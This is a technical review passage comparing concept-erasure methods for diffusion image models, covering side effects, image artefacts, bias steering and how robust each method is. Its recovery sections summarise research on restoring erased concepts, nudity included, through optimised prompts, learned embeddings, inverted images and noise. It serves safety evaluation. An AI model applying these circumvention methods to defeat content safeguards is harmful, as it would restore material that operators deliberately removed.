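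The tests on SDXL and FLUX are much more limited. They cover only characters and use no retained concepts, and Moon and colleagues describe the outcome without giving rates. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, when there were no retained concepts, text-derived and activation-derived edits both removed the target almost completely and both damaged its neighbours. Successful removal on the newer models would therefore do little to show which source of directions is better.

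The algebra behind the edit also holds less well in FLUX. Its joint attention averages text values and image values together, so multiplying only the text values by $E$ filters only part of the output. Filtering the image values too is risky, because Zhou and colleagues found that editing them could make the picture incoherent. Beyond the first layer, directions taken from the text values no longer come purely from the text.

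## Side effects on other concepts and on image quality

An edit that removes the ball from "a white golf ball on grass" may also make the model worse at drawing tennis balls, turn the grass white, or remove texture from the whole picture. Retention rates and FID tend to merge these effects, so researchers have built tests that separate them.

### Neighbouring concepts

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SEE, which covers 79 everyday objects, such as "car" and "cup", in 11 broader categories, such as "vehicle". Each prompt names an object with up to three attributes: a size, a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. Each model generates four images per prompt.

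Erasing "car" should also remove "red car" but not "red bus". To check both, Saha and colleagues used CLIP as a classifier and asked three vision-language models questions such as "Is there a red car in the image?" They tested UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, SPM (which adds small trained adapters to the model) and AdvUnlearn (which trains the model against adversarial prompts) on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of these six methods steers through the prompt, its embedding or a negative prompt.

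The table gives the results with CLIP as the classifier. The vision-language models produced similar figures.

| Method | Target and its compounds recognised | Other concepts recognised | Target's attribute seen on another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
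| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Edits did the most damage to concepts close to the target, as expected if an edit moves everything that overlaps with its target. When the target was "cup", for example, recognition of wine glasses fell from 91 per cent to 41–47 per cent in the four methods for which the paper gives figures.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found the same pattern but much less damage. It also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same 79 objects, and compared five concepts similar to each target with 15 random ones. With the unedited model, a classifier recognised about 94 per cent of the objects in both groups. After a UCE edit, it recognised 93.4 per cent of the random objects and 86.0 per cent of the similar ones. The figures were 91.6 and 79.4 per cent for MACE, and 87.8 and 74.6 per cent for ESD.

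SEE's more complicated prompts may explain part of the gap. However, the unedited model's 92 per cent score on those prompts is surprisingly high. In tests by Elfatairy and colleagues, the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 satisfied only 36.1 per cent of single positive statements, such as a request for a red cup. SEE's classifiers probably accept many images that show the right object with the wrong attributes. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which concepts editing damages than of the extent of the damage.

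In tests by Wei and colleagues, erasing a concept damaged other styles more than other objects. Recognition of styles similar to the erased style fell from 68.7 per cent to 58.1 with MACE, 30.2 with UCE and 20.0 with ESD.

FID did not reflect the damage. In the object tests, it improved from 42.85 to 34.81 with ESD and to 34.64 with UCE, even though both edits made neighbouring objects harder to recognise.

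Wei and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how much more closely generated pictures of "a person" resemble pictures of men than pictures of women. ESD raised this difference from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on what it had erased. They conclude that ESD also amplifies ethnic bias, but the CLIP scores for ethnicity stayed the same or fell. All these differences are small, so they are weak evidence of a general effect.

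### Narrower and compound descriptions

Edited models often still drew the target concept when the prompt described it more specifically. All the methods in SEE could stop a model from drawing "a bird", but the model still drew "a red bird".

Erasure results in SEE vary widely between objects. After RECE edits, CLIP still recognised teddy bears in 73.1 per cent of images and cars in 68.1 per cent, although the average over all targets was 23.1 per cent. The unedited model produced a recognisable fork in only 37.3 per cent of images, so the low figure of 12.9 per cent after editing does not show that forks are easy to erase.

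Erasing a whole category hardly worked. With "vehicle" as the target, at least 91 per cent of the images from prompts such as "car" and "large truck" still showed a vehicle, down from 96 per cent before the edit. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80 per cent for every method. (The paper reports eight, but the rate for electronics was just below 80 per cent with three methods.) The edits worked better for kitchen items, where the rate fell from 94.5 per cent to between 59 and 66 per cent.

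This result is less surprising for edits that start from a word's embedding. "Car" has its own embedding, so mapping "vehicle" to an anchor changes the output for "car" only to the extent that the two embeddings overlap. An edit to "vehicle" that also removed every car would have to affect much more than the embedding it was given, and might then damage "traffic light" as well.

An erased concept can also reappear when a prompt describes it without naming it. Wei and colleagues found that objects erased with MACE appeared in 1.4 per cent of images when the prompt named them and in 29.5 per cent when it described them at length. The unedited model produced the objects from such descriptions in 76.8 per cent of images, so the edit still had a substantial effect.

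One remedy is to erase the narrower concepts as well. Saha and colleagues erased an object's compounds, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another or all in a single edit. Erasing them one by one removed the object much more effectively. After a single edit of all 63 compounds, the models still generated couches and teddy bears. After successive edits, models edited with RECE and MACE still generated something like a couch, but none of the methods left a model that generated a teddy bear.

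A likely reason that successive closed-form edits remove targets better than a single edit is that the single edit has to compromise among all the targets at once. In a sequence, each edit starts from matrices that the previous ones have changed, so it can remove what they left behind. RECE repeats its edits for the same purpose, and when it erased 100 celebrities, it also made most other celebrities unrecognisable. Successive edits may also do more damage elsewhere, but Saha and colleagues compared the two procedures only on how well they removed the target.

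### Attributes that move to other objects

SEE tests for leaked attributes with prompts that contain two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". Models edited to remove benches sometimes drew a wooden bird. Cross-attention to "wooden" was concentrated on the bench in the unedited model but moved to the bird after the edit.

The share of images in which the other object had the target's attribute rose by 17 to 26 percentage points. Size had the highest rates after erasure, from which Saha and colleagues conclude that it leaks most. But the unedited model already scored 55.3 per cent for size, probably because it is hard to judge from a picture whether a donut is "large". The result is clearer for colour, whose rate rose from 20.4 per cent to between 45.5 and 50.1 per cent in the four methods with separate figures.

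Some of this leakage may result from successful erasure. Once the bench is gone, "wooden" remains in the prompt, and the bird is the only named object it can still describe. A fairer baseline would be the unedited model's response to a prompt in which an anchor replaces the target, such as "a wooden sphere and a bird". Without that baseline, leakage caused by damage to the model cannot be separated from leakage caused by the leftover word.

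### Objects and styles in one test

SEE cannot show whether erasing an object also harms a model's ability to produce art styles. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, created a set of images to test this. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used an online service to render every photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised images. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images and trained classifiers to recognise the objects and styles.

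The styles are artificial, but that makes them easier to score. The classifier identified 98 per cent of the styles in images from the fine-tuned model. In a similar test with styles from real paintings, a classifier identified only 56.7 per cent.

The benchmark has three main scores. If the target is "horses", unlearning accuracy is the share of images from horse prompts in which the classifier does not find a horse. In-domain retention is the share of images from other prompts in which the classifier finds the right object, and cross-domain retention is the share in which it finds the right style.

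*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for object erasure. Its table includes SalUn, which retrains only the weights that matter most for the target, and SEOT, a conditioning-side method from *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024). SEOT adjusts the prompt's embedding at every denoising step, guided by the attention maps.

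| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.15% | 55.78% | 44.23% | 64.05% |
| UCE | 94.31% | 39.35% | 34.67% | 56.11% |
| SEOT | 23.25% | 95.57% | 82.71% | 67.18% |
| SalUn | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |
| SAeUron | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |

UCE kept 39 per cent of other objects here, 67 per cent of other concepts in SEE, and 93 per cent of random objects in the tests by Wei and colleagues. The tests used different models, prompts and classifiers, and UCE also depends heavily on its list of retained concepts. A single retention figure is therefore of little use for judging UCE without that list.

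SEOT failed to remove most targets, and the classifier did not recognise the style in 17 per cent of SEOT's images. Changing the embedding can evidently disturb one part of a prompt's meaning without removing the intended part.

### Activations outside the normal range

Unlearning accuracy can be high even when an edit ruins the image, which matters for methods that edit activations. If an edit turns a horse into a grey blob, the classifier detects no horse and the benchmark counts the edit as a success.

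Cassano and colleagues studied this problem in four systems based on sparse autoencoders: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE, and an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. SAEmnesia trains the autoencoder with labels so that each concept has its own feature. G-SAE also uses labels and originally came from work on language models.

All four suppress a concept with a negative multiplier. In the golf-ball example, SAeUron's multiplier of −1 turns a feature's activation of 2.0 into −1.6, so a multiplier of −30 would turn it into −48. An ordinary picture never produces such a value, because the autoencoder's features are zero or positive.

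To see how this affects the denoiser, Cassano and colleagues recorded the activations for every object class before and after steering with the smallest, median and largest multipliers from each method's settings. At the median multiplier, between 19 and 28 per cent of the individual activation values fell outside the original distribution in the three systems based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 84 per cent in SDXL Turbo. Steering also lengthened the vectors, with some reaching 1,000, compared with a usual length of around 100.

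(The paper's formula for SAeUron omits a step in the original method, which adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the experiments omitted it too, some of the distortion comes from the autoencoder itself.)

A vision-language model then checked the images for blobs, blank areas and ghostly outlines. It found these artefacts in 2 per cent of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in 57 per cent of images made with SAeUron. Eighteen people who judged a sample of 150 images were stricter, finding artefacts in 90.7 per cent of SAEmnesia's images, compared with 39.5 per cent for the vision-language model.

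Weaker steering avoids the artefacts but often leaves the concept in the picture. When the target was horses, small multipliers did not fully remove them and large ones ruined the image. With SDXL Turbo, steering removed only 14 per cent of the targets and still produced artefacts in 61 per cent of images.

Image quality also fell for retained objects. Their FID (lower is better) was 50.56 with SAeUron and 34.88 when Cassano and colleagues used the same autoencoder to find the target but replaced the multiplier with a gentler edit.

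### Patch replacement

That gentler edit, patch embedding replacement, uses the autoencoder only as a detector. The activations of a layer form a grid, and each position corresponds to a patch of the image. The program marks a position if any feature for the target is more active there than its average. It then overwrites the vector at each marked position with one from a random unmarked position in the same grid:

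$$\tilde x_{h,w} = \begin{cases} x_{h',w'} & \text{if } (h,w) \text{ is marked} \\ x_{h,w} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For "a horse on grass", the positions that would have become the horse receive vectors from the grass or the sky. Each vector is normal because the denoiser has just computed it, though its new surroundings may not be normal. The method also doesn't require a search for the right multiplier.

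The mask has to extend slightly beyond the positions the autoencoder detects. SAeUron's removal rate was 49 per cent when the program replaced only those positions and 85 per cent when it also replaced their immediate neighbours. Information about the horse evidently spreads to adjacent patches, which would also explain why copying from the nearest unmarked position worked worse than copying from a random one.

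The table compares each system with and without patch replacement.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average | Images with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% | 84.35% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% | 93.45% | 15.5% |
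| G-SAE | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% | 89.94% | 43.1% |
| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% | 95.33% | 22.5% |

The best average, 95.33 per cent, is 3.82 points above that of SAEmnesia, the best earlier method based on sparse autoencoders, but only about one point above that of SalUn, which edits weights. This average does not account for artefacts. When Cassano and colleagues included the share of clean images as a fourth score, SAEmnesia with patch replacement had the highest average, 91.44 per cent, ahead of G-SAE at 90.88.

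In 47 comparisons between SAEmnesia with and without patch replacement, 26 people cast 885 votes for patch replacement, 42 for ordinary steering and 231 rating both images as bad. Success varied by object. With SAeUron's autoencoder, the artefact rate fell from 98 to 4 per cent for birds, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for dogs. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the autoencoder detects each object.

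Suppressing nudity can damage images in ways that the count of exposed body parts doesn't measure. SAEmnesia reduced this count from 743 to 47, but 98 per cent of its images had artefacts. Patch replacement reduced it to 27, with artefacts in 39.7 per cent of images.

### Changes in a prompt's meaning

Embedding arithmetic can also be applied too strongly, but it distorts the meaning of the prompt first. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) used it to counter social bias in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, FLUX.1 drew only women as nurses and almost only men as mechanics.

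They computed the direction for "female" from pairs of prompts, such as "a female doctor" and "a doctor", covering ten professions. They scaled each direction to length 1, then added a multiple of it, called the strength, to a new prompt's embedding. In FLUX.1 they changed only CLIP's summary vector, not T5's token vectors.

Averaging over professions was important because a "male" or "female" direction from a single profession also carries that profession's associations. When Sambandham and Schön used a direction from "mechanic" alone, 96 per cent of the generated carpenters were still men.

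Even the averaged directions overlap. "Male" and "female" have a positive cosine similarity, possibly because both make the prompt more specific about a person. If, for example, "male" were $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "female" were $(0.8, -0.6)$, their cosine similarity would be 0.28. Subtracting "male" from a prompt would then move it towards "female" along the second coordinate, but away from both along the first. Adding "female" would make the same change along the second coordinate, but move the prompt towards both along the first.

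Adding directions together works fairly well. For instance, the sum of the "black" and "female" directions is close to the direction from prompts that contain both words. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.87 for every combination of race and gender, which means an angle of less than about 30 degrees. In most cases, the two directions produced the intended group at rates within 3 percentage points of each other.

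The steering strength needed to change the gender of the people pictured depends on the prompt. In FLUX.1, carpenters changed from mostly male to mostly female at a strength of about 0.75, while nurses changed from female to male at about 1.5. Above 3, fewer and fewer of the pictures looked like carpenters or nurses.

Sambandham and Schön measured this loss with a "concept coherence score". Three vision-language models answer whether the person in the image is, for example, a nurse, and the score is their average probability of "yes". In a check using the concept "carpenter", real photographs of carpenters had a median score above 0.45 and unrelated images scored below 0.25, so a fall of 0.1 is substantial.

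They also adapted Concept Algebra, which changes noise predictions, to both image models. The next table compares it with embedding arithmetic at a strength of 1.25, on professions that were not used to find the directions. Each cell gives gender balance, then coherence. Gender balance is an entropy, which is 1 for equal numbers of men and women, 0.72 for an 80 to 20 split, and 0 for only one gender.

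| Model and profession | Unedited | Concept Algebra | Embedding arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, firefighter | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.61 |
| FLUX.1, mechanic | 0.08 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.60 |
| FLUX.1, flight attendant | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.59 | 0.99 / 0.62 |
| FLUX.1, nurse | 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, firefighter | 0.10 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.62 |
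| Stable Diffusion 3.5, mechanic | 0.00 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, flight attendant | 0.00 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, nurse | 0.00 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.61 |

Embedding arithmetic gave a better gender balance than Concept Algebra in seven of the eight cases and never scored lower on coherence. It also varied race far better, because the version tested combines directions for race and gender. Concept Algebra has the stronger mathematical justification, so its poorer results may reflect the difficulty of adapting it to newer models, which Sambandham and Schön did themselves.

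Steering a single summary vector changes the whole picture, so "a team of doctors" could become a team of only women or only men. The method also cannot give two people in a scene different genders. Neither problem can show up in portraits of one person.

### How the damage depends on the method

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports results for several kinds of intervention on the same retained concepts. Its method, CARE, changes cross-attention values, as AdaVD does. The figures for the other methods come from tests by AdaVD's developers. The table shows FID after each method erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the unedited model's images as the reference. A low value means that images of a retained concept hardly changed.

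| Method | What it changes | Mickey Mouse | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Noise predictions | 59.58 | 67.51 | 55.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Noise predictions | 48.12 | 41.95 | 49.08 |
| Concept Ablation | Weights | 38.44 | 27.76 | 27.36 |
| MACE | Weights | 118.01 | 43.27 | 65.97 |
| SPM | Added adapters | 33.06 | 19.61 | 18.26 |
| AdaVD | Activations | 5.72 | 2.32 | 6.07 |
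| CARE | Activations | 4.43 | 1.95 | 5.32 |

The two methods that act on noise predictions changed pictures of legislators about as much as pictures of Mickey Mouse. The next three methods in the table, which change weights or add adapters, changed pictures of Mickey Mouse most, because he resembles Snoopy more than legislators do. This fits the results from SEE.

FID can change a lot even when the model can draw a concept. With "Snoopy" as a negative prompt, the CLIP score for dogs fell only from 24.27 to 23.89, so the model still drew dogs, but different ones. That is still a side effect for someone who wants to remove one object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. SAFREE's edits to the prompt embedding also raised FID in Moon and colleagues' style tests.

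AdaVD changed other concepts so little partly because it subtracts almost nothing from tokens that do not resemble the target. CARE refines the direction of the subtraction. If the rows of $B$ are the values of $M$ retained concepts and $t$ is the target's value, it subtracts along

$$d = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{T}B + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

Suppose the retained concepts vary only along the first of two coordinates, with an average square of 1, and $\gamma = 0.5$. A target at $(0.8, 0.6)$ then gives $d = (0.53, 1.2)$, so the edit acts mainly on the second coordinate, which distinguishes the target from the retained concepts. With a very large $\gamma$, CARE becomes the same as AdaVD.

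Protecting retained concepts too strongly prevents erasure. At $\gamma = 0.05$, the CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 29.99, compared with about 31 for the unedited model, while at $\gamma = 0.2$ it was 17.19. Retaining concepts closely related to the target also weakened erasure. The score rose to 22.88 because the protected directions included much of what the edit was supposed to remove.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* presents CARE as better than AdaVD at preserving other concepts, and the celebrity tests support this. When Bruce Lee was the target, the FID for Tom Cruise fell from 13.11 with AdaVD to 5.89 with CARE, and his CLIP score did not change. In the cartoon tests, however, erasing Snoopy with CARE lowered SpongeBob's CLIP score from 27.30 to 22.74, about as low as Mickey Mouse's score when Mickey was CARE's target. AdaVD left SpongeBob's score at 27.25. The drop with CARE is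 hard to reconcile with its low FID for SpongeBob, 7.42.

AdaVD and the sparse-autoencoder methods both edit activations, but AdaVD barely disturbed other concepts, while the sparse-autoencoder methods filled images with artefacts when they used strong negative multipliers. AdaVD removes at most roughly the part of a vector that points towards the target, which leaves the rest within its usual range. A multiplier of −30 pushes the vector far past that point. Unnatural activations are therefore a risk of steering forcefully more than of editing activations in general. AdaVD's gentler approach is less robust, however, as its poor results in recovery tests showed.

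## Whether erased concepts can be recovered

Recovery tests are meant to show whether an edited model has lost the ability to draw an erased concept, such as golf balls, or has only stopped responding to the words for it. They use five methods to bring the concept back: optimised inputs, images that already contain all or part of the concept, extra noise during generation, changes to the model's activations, and further training.

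### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which an erasure can work. In avoidance, the edit redirects the guidance that the prompt provides and leaves the model's ability to draw the target largely intact. In destruction, the edit makes images of the target unlikely whatever guides the model. The equation behind classifier-free guidance gives a rough picture of the difference:

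$$\nabla\log p(z_t|e) = \nabla\log p(z_t) + \nabla\log p(e|z_t)$$

Avoidance changes the last term, which ties the image to the prompt, while destruction changes the term before it, which describes the images the model tends to produce regardless of the prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested seven edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten objects and three art styles. Four were made with UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD, and the other three with methods that aim more directly to destroy the target concept. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes worse at denoising images of the target. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to be better at the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the target back and trains the model against them.

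The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target. The last column gives its accuracy on concepts that nobody had erased.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimised embeddings | Optimised prompts | Partial images | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
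| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The methods differ little under ordinary prompts, where none left the target in more than 4.4 per cent of images, but they differ widely under optimised embeddings. UCE's high recovery rate is unsurprising because its edit amounts to a fixed change of the text embedding, so a search only has to find the embeddings that now lead to the target.

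The three methods that best resisted optimised embeddings also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised the target concepts in about 78 per cent of the unedited model's images. Compared with that figure, UCE's 75.0 per cent on unrelated concepts suggests little loss of accuracy, and gradient ascent's 52.2 per cent suggests a loss of about a third. General damage alone cannot explain gradient ascent's recovery rate of 0.6 per cent, because the model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably.

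Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the target as the edits grew stronger. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to replace each target with one consistent substitute, as one would expect if guidance still works but the model can no longer generate the target. ESD produced more varied images, closer to those the model generates without a prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because an avoidance method can also produce a consistent substitute, as UCE does by design when it maps "golf ball" to "sphere".

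### The same objective applied to different weights

ESD-x and ESD-u are the cleanest comparison in the table because they apply essentially the same training objective to different weights. ESD-x trains the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u trains the rest. With optimised embeddings, the erased concept reappeared in 65.9 per cent of images for ESD-x and 31.8 per cent for ESD-u. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was almost the same, at 71.3 and 70.4 per cent.

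Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found a similar difference with a test that changes activations inside the edited model. For each of 13 concepts, ESD-u's recovery rate was equal to or lower than ESD-x's. The average rate was 28 per cent for ESD-u and 49 per cent for ESD-x.

An internal edit may therefore be easier to get around when it changes only the layers that read the text. UCE, RECE and ESD-x make that kind of edit, and they had the three highest recovery rates with optimised embeddings. However, ESD-u also changes many more weights than ESD-x, so comparing the two does not show whether the location of the changes made the difference. ESD-u's advantage nearly disappeared when Lu and colleagues added noise during generation, with recovery rates of 27.7 per cent for ESD-u and 30.7 per cent for ESD-x.

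### Partial images and added noise

In the table's partial-image test, the original model ran the first fifth of the denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. STEREO, which had resisted optimised prompts better than any other method, came third in this test, behind gradient ascent and task vectors. RECE fell from third to fifth. STEREO and RECE both include a search for embeddings that still produce the target, which may protect them more against unusual text than against a partly formed image.

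A picture half-finished by the original model already contains information about the target. The edited model only has to render a golf ball whose outline is already there, rather than produce one from pure noise. When the original model ran half as many steps, STEREO's rate fell from 21.2 to 3.2 per cent, while UCE's was still 42.7 per cent.

In another test, the models filled in a blank square at the centre of a picture of the target. The classifier recognised the target in 62 to 69 per cent of the edited models' results, but it was given the whole picture, and the square covered only about a fifth of that. The CLIP score inside the square is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO. Task vectors had withstood optimised embeddings well, but the model edited with them could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's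 *The Starry Night*.

Adding noise lets the sampler move further from the path the edit set it on, without an optimised input or a supplied picture. In some cases this brought back a church when both kinds of optimised input had failed. The recovery rates are not directly comparable with the others, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 images for each prompt and kept the one most similar to the target, which shows the target more often than a single image would.

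### Embeddings and images as inputs

Most erasure research concentrates on prompts. CASE's low recovery rates, for example, were measured only with unusual prompts. Personalised generation and image editing also use other inputs. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested three edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on these inputs. It used ten everyday objects and animals, and ran some tests both with and without access to the edited model's weights.

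| Input | Access to edited weights | ESD | UCE | RECELER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | No | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimised prompts | No | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embeddings | No | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embeddings | Yes | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted images, empty prompt | No | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted images, empty prompt | Yes | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

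RECELER trains against adversarial prompts, and optimised prompts recovered erased concepts from it no more often than ordinary prompts did. It also resisted embeddings learned on the original model, but only partly resisted those learned on the edited model. Access to the weights more than doubled the recovery rate for all three methods.

Inverted images are pictures that a program has converted back into starting noise by running the denoising process in reverse. Running the same model forwards from that noise, with an empty prompt, should roughly reconstruct the picture whatever the model has learned about its subject. Weng and colleagues treat the resulting rates as the most serious weakness of erasure methods, but a useful control would be a model that had never seen the target. Without that control, the results for learned embeddings are better evidence that erasure methods leave the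 model able to draw the target.

### Whether robustness has to cost preservation

In tests by Lu and colleagues, the erasure methods most resistant to optimised embeddings were the worst at preserving unrelated concepts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that part of this trade-off comes from a poor choice of training target.

ESD pushes the model away from one word. For nudity, Li and colleagues found that this substantially changed the model's noise predictions for that word and a close synonym, but changed its predictions for other related words much less. AEGIS replaces the word in ESD's training target with an embedding that it repeatedly adjusts towards the centre of the whole group of related words. This change alone reduced the recovery rate for ESD from 76.1 to 26.1 per cent.

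AEGIS also limits how far the weights move from their original values, without needing a list of retained concepts. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasing loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ the difference between the current and original weights. If their dot product is negative, the next training step would carry the weights further from the original model. AEGIS then uses

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{g_e\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

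where $\omega$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. For example, if $g_e = (1, 0)$, $g_r = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $\omega = 1$, the corrected gradient is $(0.64, 0.48)$. This is perpendicular to $g_r$, so a small step along it erases the target without increasing the distance from the original weights.

The table gives the results for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two recovery tests optimise prompts against a model's own predictions, and the third prepares its prompts without access to the edited model.

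| Method | First test | Second test | Third test | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.70 | 31.1 |
| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.10 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.18 | 30.2 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.27 | 28.6 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.62 | 28.7 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.43 | 30.3 |

AEGIS was the most robust method in the table and had better FID and CLIP scores than ESD, STEREO and SalUn. By these measures, greater robustness did not require worse preservation. However, both measures are general and can miss damage to neighbouring concepts.

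Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, put more weight on neighbours, such as other celebrities when the target is Barack Obama. Their method trains the key and value matrices under two limits. With $p_e$ for the target's embedding, $p_g$ for the anchor's, and $W_0$ for the original matrix, training penalises the model unless

$$\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_e) \le m_{push}, \qquad \frac{\cos(Wp_e, W_0p_g)}{\cos(W_0p_e, W_0p_g)} \ge m_{pull}$$

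The first condition requires the target's output to differ enough from the original. The second requires it to keep a set share of its original similarity to the anchor, 40 per cent in the main experiments. If "golf ball" starts with a similarity of 0.5 to "sphere", it must keep at least 0.2. UCE instead tries to move the target's output all the way to the anchor's, which can require a larger change.

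For a given level of erasure, this restraint preserved other celebrities and art styles better than competing methods did. When the target was a character or a product, Chatthee and colleagues measured preservation only on everyday captions, and their method again had the best trade-off. The next table shows the results for nudity. CMMD is a distance between sets of images, like FID but based on CLIP's features. Lower values mean better preservation.

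| Method | Optimised prompts | Learned embeddings | CMMD (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 92% | 79% | 4.05 |
| ESD | 92% | 69% | 13.94 |
| DUO | 47% | 1% | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 8% | 4% | 139.47 |
| Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring | 83% | 20% | 1.43 |

The new method's robustness depends heavily on the test, with recovery rates of 83 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. STEREO was robust in both but changed ordinary images far more than any other method. DUO was more robust than ESD in both tests and also preserved ordinary images better, so the trade-off between robustness and preservation is not a simple one.

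The studies also report different amounts of damage from STEREO. Li and colleagues found that it raised FID only from 16.70 to 18.27, whereas Chatthee and colleagues measured severe changes, and Lu and colleagues found low accuracy on unrelated concepts. Testing AEGIS directly on neighbouring concepts would therefore show more about how well it preserves them than another FID score would.

### What a certificate covers

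A recovery test can show that a concept is recoverable, but a failed search may have stopped too early. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) measured how the recovery of sexual content from SD-Turbo, a fast model, depends on the number of queries. With 100 queries, their searches recovered nothing from models edited with ESD or UCE. With 10,000, they succeeded 8 per cent of the time for ESD and 65 per cent for UCE, and the rates were still rising.

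They propose a statistical upper bound to supplement such searches. Their program shifts the embeddings of prompts about the target along a direction associated with it. One classifier checks whether each shifted embedding still represents the target. The edited model generates images from those that pass, and a second classifier looks for the target in the images. If $\hat p_1$ is the share of embeddings that fail the first check and $\hat p_2$ is the share of images that show the target, the certificate states that

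$$p \le \hat p_1 + \hat p_2 + \varepsilon$$

with a confidence of 99 per cent. Here $p$ is the true probability that the model generates the target from embeddings of this kind, and $\varepsilon$ covers the classifiers' error rates and the uncertainty from sampling.

The sampling margins come from Hoeffding's inequality. In $n$ independent trials, the observed rate falls short of the true rate by $m$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-2nm^2)$. Keeping that probability at or below 0.004 for a margin of 0.015 takes about 12,270 images.

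For violence in an unedited SDXL-Turbo, $\hat p_1$ was 0.268, $\hat p_2$ was 0.158 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.311. These give a bound of 73.7 per cent, although the second classifier found violence in only 15.8 per cent of the images. Most of the bound comes from classifier errors and counting every embedding that failed the first check as if it had produced violence, so a high bound is weak evidence that a concept is easy to recover.

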